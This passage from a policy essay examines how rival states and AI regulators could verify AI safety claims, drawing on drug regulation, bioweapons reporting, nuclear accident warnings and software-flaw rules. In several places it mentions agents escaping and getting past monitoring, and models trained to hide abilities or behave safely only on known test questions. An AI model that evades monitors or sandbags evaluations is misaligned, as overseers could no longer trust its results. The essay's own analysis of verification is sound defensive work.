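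Other assumptions fit AI badly. In the model, a state that has built a new weapon shows it off to gain bargaining power. But the owner of an AI system that is unusually good at hacking has a reason to hide it, because its targets would otherwise fix their software. The model also assumes that a state can't arm very far before its rival reacts, but AI capabilities can improve quickly. Over a single summer, Z.ai more than tripled its score on one hacking test between two AI models with the same base.

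False alarms are also more likely, because the same chips can serve a chatbot or train a hacking model, and an inspector could easily mistake one for the other. The basic model rules out false alarms, although a modest number would not change its results. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to give up the valuable civilian ones.

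Coe and Vaynman also describe agreements that need no inspectors because each side can see enough from outside. In AI, open-weight models come closest to allowing this. American officials can download a Chinese model and test it, but Chinese officials can't do the same with the leading American models. Beijing would therefore need more cooperation from Washington than Washington would need from Beijing, at least for released models.

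Rivals may still accept some monitoring when domestic politics makes the future uncertain. In a later book, Vaynman argues that under this uncertainty, states that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a risk on intensive verification.

### An institution that can keep secrets

A state can also give its evidence to an institution that publishes only the conclusions. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call information sensitive if others could respond to it in ways that harm whoever disclosed it. For example, when Germany released drone photographs during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders learned what outsiders could see and were able to destroy mass graves.

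Someone with such evidence may have reasons both to publish it and to withhold it. Deleting the sensitive parts seldom solves the problem, because readers who know that the sender has a stake in the outcome will doubt a conclusion presented without its evidence. Carnegie and Carson propose that international organisations receive the evidence in confidence, have their own experts check it and then announce what they found. By their count, almost half of international organisations already have some process for protecting confidential material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would create a similar body for AI, which would receive intelligence from all member states and keep it confidential.

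This works only if states consider the organisation neutral and competent, and no organisation seems to have that standing in AI yet. The AI Office has experts and a duty of confidentiality, but it is part of the EU. The Chinese government might give the Office's verdict on a French developer no more weight than a statement from the French government. Much of the expertise needed to check claims about frontier models is also inside the companies that make them.

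An organisation can tolerate some leaks. In a draft of the book, Carnegie and Carson cite an official who said members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. The systems still kept the information from almost everyone else. Such leaks are more worrying for AI, because the states with the best hackers may also have laboratories that could use a stolen file.

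Governments would also choose what to submit. If each reported escapes at its rivals' laboratories but none at its own, the organisation could check every report correctly and still have a misleading picture.

### When a result is itself a hint

Disclosure does little harm if nobody can act on it. Carnegie and Carson give the example of a country that hears about a new weapon but cannot build one. By that reasoning, an American developer loses little when officials in Nairobi read its test scores, but it may lose more when researchers at a laboratory with its own chips read them.

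That laboratory could benefit from a score even without an explanation of how the developer achieved it. Suppose the laboratory is considering a $100 million project that would be worth $300 million if it succeeded. It puts the chance of success at 20%, which makes the expected return $60 million, so it declines. Then it learns from the score that an American model already has the ability it was aiming for, and raises its estimate to 60%. The expected return is now $180 million, and the project goes ahead.

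This matters mainly for unreleased models, because rivals can find out for themselves what a model does once customers can use it. The risk of giving a rival such a hint is therefore a good reason to protect California's internal-use summaries, but a poor one for withholding scores on models already on sale.

### What different items reassure about and reveal

| Item | What it can reassure a rival about | What it can reveal |
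|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scores | The model is below a danger level | That a capability is possible, and how far ahead the developer is |
| Test methods | The developer looks for severe risks competently | Questions that a developer could train a model to pass |
| Safeguards | Criminals would struggle to misuse the model | How to get around the safeguards |
| Security measures | Thieves would struggle to take the weights, and the model to escape | Weak points in the defences |
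| Compute | Training was no larger than the developer declared | The likely scale of the next model |
| Incident causes | An intrusion was an accident | Unrepaired flaws and failures of monitoring |

A developer can often reassure a rival with less detail than the rival would like. For instance, it could say that a model scored below a threshold without giving the score. It could also tell a foreign government which servers an escaped agent used, but fix its monitoring before explaining how the agent got past it.

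General descriptions of test methods are among the safest items to share, but the test questions need protection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to hide its abilities or to behave safely only on those tasks. Questions can also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of roughly half of 31 models.

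Security measures are the hardest thing to disclose, because the rival that wants proof that the weights can't be stolen may also be the most likely to steal them. Even inspectors who came only to count chips could learn about the hardware's vulnerabilities and the security systems around it, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). A developer might do better to report that an outside team spent a month trying to steal the weights and failed, since this would help a thief much less than a description of the defences.

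### Why assurances need a cost

Private diplomatic assurances are a standard example of what political scientists call cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker. A developer that has lost control of its models can claim they are contained as easily as one that hasn't, so a rival learns little from the claim.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could use signals that require a sacrifice to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Spending money up front works badly because an aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from being believed, so it would spend the money too. Similarly, a careless developer might fund a large safety team to appear careful.

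A public promise is more credible if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to its reputation would restrain a country whose AI had made it far more powerful than all others. They add that leaders change, so even a sincere promise may not last. They see more potential in a state putting up something valuable that it gets back by keeping its word. For example, a developer could deposit $500 million with a neutral body and forfeit it if inspectors found an AI escape that the developer had concealed. Such arrangements have little precedent.

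A statement about a model's current state is easier to make credible than a promise about how a superpower will behave, because a regulator can punish false statements about the model. But the penalty has to be large enough to deter lying. If a false claim about containment is worth $10 million to a developer and has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make the lie unprofitable, leaving aside lawsuits and lost customers. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover would exceed $100 million for any company with turnover above about $3.3 billion.

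Outside checks reduce the penalty needed. If they raised the chance of discovery to 50%, any penalty above $20 million would be enough. A foreign rival could also take part in some checks itself, whereas it can only hope that another country's regulator would punish that country's leading company. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats agreeing to an audit as a signal, and notes that outsiders may find commitments about AI hard to assess because the tasks involved are so complex.

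### A worked comparison

The numbers below are illustrative. How much a disclosure reassures a rival and how much harm it does by revealing information are on the same arbitrary scale.

| Disclosure | Reassurance | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Summary | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Attestation by an inspector the rival trusts | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Attestation by an inspector the rival distrusts | 0 | 1 | −1 |

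The full report reassures the rival most, but the developer would be better off saying nothing. An attestation, in which an inspector reads the full report and vouches for its conclusions, is the best choice if the rival trusts the inspector. If the probability of that trust is p, the attestation's expected value is 4p − 1. The summary's value is 2, so the attestation is better than the summary only if p exceeds 75%.

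That threshold assumes the rival believes the summary. If the rival suspected the developer of leaving out bad results, the summary might reassure by only 1.5 and be worth 0.5. The attestation would then be better if the chance of the rival trusting it were above 37.5%. An inspector whom Beijing only half trusts could therefore be worth hiring if Beijing trusts the company even less.

The costs also depend on who reads the disclosure and when. If the rival could not use the full report, or if it described a model two years out of date, the report's cost might fall from 8 to 1. This would raise its net value to 4, the highest of all.

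### Summaries, inspectors and reading rooms

Aggregate summaries, such as the yearly totals Cal OES must produce, can show how many reports a regulator received, but they don't let a rival check whether the developers described the incidents correctly. Carnegie and Carson add that aggregate figures are often too vague to settle a dispute even when readers believe them. If a regulator announced that all eight models it had reviewed were acceptable, a foreign ministry would still need to know which tests they had passed.

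Joint inspectors can check a site directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspections of data centres possible today, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspector could confirm that a building holds 10,000 chips without knowing what they will run the next day. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site visits as invasive and suggests video inspections as a milder option, since they intrude mainly during setup.

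Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. That is true, but more access also reveals more about a developer's capabilities, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman identified. A third party that reports only whether the developer complied could reduce this exposure. Both sides would have to trust the third party to report violations honestly and to keep the other side's spies out.

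In a supervised reading room, visitors can read a confidential file but not copy it. They can confirm that the file exists and that its details support the public summary, but not that the details are true. This arrangement protects long technical material fairly well, because nobody can memorise thousands of lines of code, but it doesn't protect a fact that fits in one sentence, such as that a model has found a way to do something rival developers thought impossible. The developer could remove that sentence before the visit, but visitors would then have to trust the developer's choice of what to remove.

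### Cryptographic commitments and secure hardware

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer prove later that it has not changed a document. The developer runs the document through a public formula that produces a short string of characters, called a hash, and publishes only the hash. When the developer releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the hashes. If even one word has changed, the hashes will almost certainly differ.

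A rival may be able to work out the contents of a short document from its hash. If the document contained only a score between 0.0% and 100.0%, the rival could hash all 1,001 possible scores and find the match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before hashing it. Hash commitments suit incident logs, which become less sensitive once the developer has repaired the flaw. However, they don't show that the original log was accurate, and they don't reassure a rival until the developer releases the log.

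Secure hardware can check a claim without releasing the document or the model. Trask and colleagues used an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The chip signs a hash of the software it is running. Before sending anything in, the developer and the tester each check that the hash matches the software they expect. Once both approve the code, the test runs and only the agreed results come out.

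In a pilot, the nonprofit AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions about hazards such as weapons and cyberattacks. The test was meant to keep the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing results of this kind in a public registry, where foreign governments could read them.

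A distrustful rival would object to the pilot because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the enclave, and AVERI had to accept some proprietary Google code it could not fully inspect. The chips came from Intel and Nvidia, so a Chinese ministry would have to trust American companies at nearly every step. Trask and colleagues acknowledge the software problems and plan to work on them. They also accept that an enclave offers no protection if the chip maker and the cloud provider conspire.

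*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world instead of relying on trusted chips. This produces raw evidence of how the owner used the computers, but someone still has to compare it with the owner's claims.

Size is another obstacle, because the pilot used a single Nvidia chip and a small model, while the largest models need many chips working together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that secure output from a single chip might give auditors too little information. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics to prove a statement without revealing anything else, would rely less on trusted chips, but *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls the amount of computing they need prohibitive.

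The more ambitious proposals would attach tamper-resistant devices to AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that such devices could help resolve the conflict between transparency and security. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several more years to develop.

### Models that nobody declares

Even a perfect test of one model provides no information about another that the developer keeps hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing. Finding undeclared computing requires accounting for all the work done in known data centres and looking for secret ones. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so smaller projects could escape notice.

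Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an agreement. Three rely on technology: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that a model can satisfy a technical rule and still be dangerous if the rule is based on the wrong measure.

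*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, including some for finding covert projects, and weighs their benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy. A government could start with whistleblower programmes, which need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person independently had a 0.1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 86% for a team of 2,000 and about 2% for a team of 20.

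## How regulators in other fields share confidential files across borders

American and European drug regulators exchange trade secrets under signed promises of confidentiality, without secure chips or zero-knowledge proofs. They took 14 years to extend those promises to their most sensitive files. Governments have also tried to share information about biological research, nuclear accidents and software flaws, with mixed results.

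### Drug regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the EU. Many companies apply to both and make the product for both markets in the same factories, so each regulator holds files that would save the other regulator work.

FDA's *International Agreements & Information Sharing* distinguishes cooperative arrangements, in which regulators say they are willing to work together, from confidentiality commitments, which the FDA must have before it can send a foreign regulator non-public information. In AI, the mission statement of the international network of testing institutes resembles a cooperative arrangement, but no AI regulator is known to have signed a confidentiality commitment.

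The EU and the United States have had confidentiality arrangements for medicines since 2003, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet, but the FDA still blacked out trade secrets. The European Medicines Agency's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017) announced a new commitment that let the FDA share full inspection reports. The commitment also covers other non-public information about medicines, before and after they reach the market.

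In the text on the FDA's website, the EMA and the Commission's health department promise to:

- refuse public requests for the FDA's files where the exceptions in EU access law allow it;
- use trade secrets from factory inspections only for civil and administrative regulation;
- tell the FDA promptly if a court or parliament tries to obtain its files, unless this would harm the inquiry;
- tell the FDA about any change in EU law that would make these promises harder to keep.

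The EU bodies also certified that they had the power to obtain the inspection secrets themselves, so the FDA's reports spared them some inspections but gave them only information they already had the right to obtain. Few governments could certify the same for a Model Report, because few could compel a developer to hand one over.

American law expressly lets the FDA share certain trade secrets with foreign governments. Before the FDA could share them with EU bodies, its head had to certify that those bodies had the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them. Article 78(5) of the AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power to share confidential information.

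*EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the FDA must sign an agreement with each EU country before that country can see inspection reports with trade secrets unredacted. The French regulator's commitment is in the FDA's *Agence nationale de securite du medicament et des produits de sante*. If AI regulators copied this model, an American agreement with the European Commission would not cover Germany or Ireland.

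The commitment creates no legal rights, and the FDA decides case by case what to send. The FDA could stop sending files if the EU published a secret, which deters the EU because it wants more files. The commitment's text is still on the FDA's website, so the 2020 theft of vaccine documents from the EMA does not seem to have ended the arrangement.

A stolen drug application mostly helps a competing company, whereas a stolen Model Report could also help a state judge or copy a capability with military uses. Drug companies also need permission to sell in most countries, so regulators there already hold similar files, while an AI developer can release a model in most countries without filing anything.

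### What drug companies left out of their announcements

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. For years the FDA kept most of these letters confidential, and companies chose what to tell the public. This gave FDA researchers an unusual chance to compare the confidential letters with the companies' public statements.

*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie et al., BMJ, 2015) covers all 61 drug applications that first received a non-approval letter between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers split the letters and the companies' press releases into separate statements and looked for matches. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee et al., 2021) covers letters in which the FDA refuses to begin a review.

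| | Complete response letters | Refuse-to-file letters |
|---|---|---|
| Letters studied | 61 | 103 |
| Letters the company did not announce | 11 (18%) | 87 (84%) |
| Statements or reasons in the letters | 687 | 644 |
| Statements or reasons the company disclosed | 93 (14%) | 35 (5%) |

The average complete response letter contained about 11 statements, and the company's press release matched one or two of them. Some omissions are expected because press releases are short. But seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the press releases mentioned this.

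The researchers worked for the FDA and were arguing for more transparency, as the title of RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency* indicates. Even so, their counts are the best available evidence of how much a company leaves out when only its regulator can check.

A foreign ministry reading the public summary of a Model Report is in much the same position as an investor reading one of those press releases. System cards are far longer than press releases, so they may omit less. The AI Office could check this by repeating the BMJ study with Model Reports and their public summaries. If it published only the match rate, foreign governments would know how far to trust the summaries without any file leaving the office.

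The FDA has since started publishing the letters. In July 2025 it released more than 200. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) points out that most were already public and that all concerned products the agency had later approved. In September it released 89 more, on pending or withdrawn applications. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) notes that the public had never had access to such letters before.

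The FDA also promised to publish new letters promptly. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information but keeps the companies' names. Regulators in Nairobi and Beijing can now read, without signing a confidentiality agreement, why the FDA turned down a drug.

FDA's *Complete Response Letters* describes the letters as the agency's own analysis of a company's data, so the FDA can publish its verdict and keep the application confidential. The AI Office can't easily do the same because it doesn't approve models before they go on sale, so it has no reason to write such letters. Its nearest equivalent would be a decision to fine a developer or restrict a model, and such decisions will be much rarer.

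### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but provides no inspectors. Since 1987, its members have had a system of annual reports on topics including their high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories. The convention has 189 member states, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

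| Year | Reports submitted | Public share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 104 or 106 | 30% |
| 2024 | 113 | Roughly 40% in a typical year |
| 2025 | 108 by September 12 | 35% in mid-August |

*BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) gives the first figure for 2023, and CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives the second. The public shares for the later years come from a talk by the head of the support unit, in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Participation is improving. The number of members that had never submitted a report fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025.

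Every government in the treaty, including the United States, Russia and China, can read a restricted report, though journalists and researchers can't. This is far more open than anything AI regulators have arranged, but many governments make little use of it. In late 2024 the support unit polled about 60 of the officials who handle these reports. Of those, 29% never looked at other countries' reports, 30% hardly ever did, and only 7%, about four people, read them regularly.

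Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts and concluded that the reports had not meaningfully increased confidence that countries were obeying the treaty. Their interviewees thought states were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything that others couldn't find elsewhere. No one checks the reports. The support unit has four staff positions and no mandate to analyse them. Translating every report by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the treaty's budget.

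The experts did find some benefits. Several delegations said that compiling the report had taught them about laboratories and programmes in their own countries, and poorer states used the reports to find partners and aid. A government setting up AI reporting might also learn about AI work in its own country, even if no foreign official read the results.

The comparison with AI is weakest on enforcement. Under the convention, states describe their own activities and don't agree on whether they have to, whereas the AI Office receives reports from companies that it can question and fine, and whose models it can test. But a ministry that obtained ten Model Reports would still need people who could understand them, and the record of the convention suggests that many ministries would not find the time to study them.

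### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. By September, governments had adopted a treaty requiring earlier warnings. OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

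The treaty applies if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. In the text reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the responsible government must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must promptly follow up with what it knows about:

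- the time, place and nature of the accident;
- the facility involved;
- the cause and how the accident may develop;
- the amount and type of material released;
- the weather and the results of radiation monitoring;
- protective measures outside the site.

Recipients may use these follow-up details freely unless the government marks them as confidential. Each party must name a contact point that is available at all times. Affected countries can ask further questions, which the government must answer promptly if it reasonably can.

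The IAEA must also pass the first notification to any country that may be affected, even one that has not joined the treaty. Excluded states have no such protection under any arrangement for sharing AI safety information among allies or under the planned channel between the United States and China.

The treaty failed in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope found in used nuclear fuel, but no government reported a release. In a 2019 study in the journal PNAS, Masson and colleagues identified the Mayak reprocessing plant in Russia as a likely source. Russia denied that the plant was responsible.

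The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to threaten anyone's health, so Russia could argue that the treaty did not require a warning even if the material came from Mayak. AI incident laws have the same weakness because they also depend largely on harm.

European scientists learned of the ruthenium anyway because their own instruments detected it. AI differs most here, because a failure inside a laboratory or a company's private network may leave nothing for a foreign government to detect. A nuclear operator can also use the wind to predict which countries to warn, whereas an AI developer may need weeks to find out whose servers an agent entered.

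If a country without nuclear activities borders a nuclear state that refuses to join the treaty, it can ask the IAEA to study how to set up a suitable radiation monitoring system on its territory, and the IAEA must do so. A similar provision for AI could help countries without AI developers detect intrusions into hospitals and power grids, so that they depend less on being told about them by others.

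### Software flaws

China's rules on security flaws in network products took effect on September 1, 2021. Makers of network hardware and software must report a newly discovered flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that the ministry shares these reports with China's national cyber emergency team. The team makes vulnerability reports available to its partners, which include the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and Beijing Topsec, a security company with past links to military hacking.

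Access to a particular flaw doesn't prove that Chinese spies used it. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hackers based in China had increased their use of previously unknown flaws, and thought the new rules had probably contributed. It inferred this largely from the timing, and the hackers may have found many of those flaws themselves.

The rules also affect whom companies tell first. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used in products worldwide, and reported it to the foundation that maintains it. The next month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. A Chinese AI developer that discovered a dangerous failure would have reason to consider that suspension before telling anyone abroad.

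A confidential filing held by a regulator can therefore still reach people who want to use it against other countries. This risk exists in the United States as well as China. American agencies keep some of the software flaws they discover for their own use, after an internal review. SB 53 allows federal bodies to receive incident reports and does not exclude intelligence agencies.

AI filings are usually less dangerous if a spy obtains them than details of unrepaired software flaws, which a hacker can use immediately. But a flaw loses most of its value once someone repairs it, while knowledge of how a developer trained its model can stay useful for longer.

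### Which conditions AI regulators meet

Five conditions distinguish the exchanges that worked from those that did not. The AI Office meets more of them than the regulators in California or China do.

| Condition | Experience elsewhere | AI Office | Cal OES | CAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express legal power to send files abroad | The FDA has one that covers trade secrets | Yes | No | No |
| A recipient that has promised confidentiality | The FDA sends nothing non-public without this | None known | None known | None known |
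| Limits on how recipients use the files | The EU promised to use inspection secrets only for regulation; Chinese flaw reports reach an intelligence agency | Partly | Few | Few |
| Someone who can check the contents | Drug regulators inspect factories; nobody checks the bioweapons reports | Yes, since August 2026 | No duty to test models | Yes, mainly for content |
| A clear trigger for warning other countries | The nuclear treaty has one | No | No | No |

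The AI Office's main problem is that it has nobody to exchange files with. The FDA and the EMA regulate the same companies under similar laws, and each has files the other wants. The United States has no federal AI regulator with files to offer, and Britain's AI Security Institute can't compel developers to provide any.

If AI regulators signed a first arrangement in 2027 and then moved as slowly as drug regulators did, they would not exchange full files until 2041. They could go faster by copying the FDA's text, but they would still have to show that they could keep secrets.

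Governments adopted the treaty on nuclear accident warnings only five months after Chernobyl. They can agree to share warnings much more easily than files, because warnings reveal fewer secrets. AI regulators could start with the treaty's simplest parts: a contact point available at all times and a duty to warn any country in danger, even if it has not signed the treaty.
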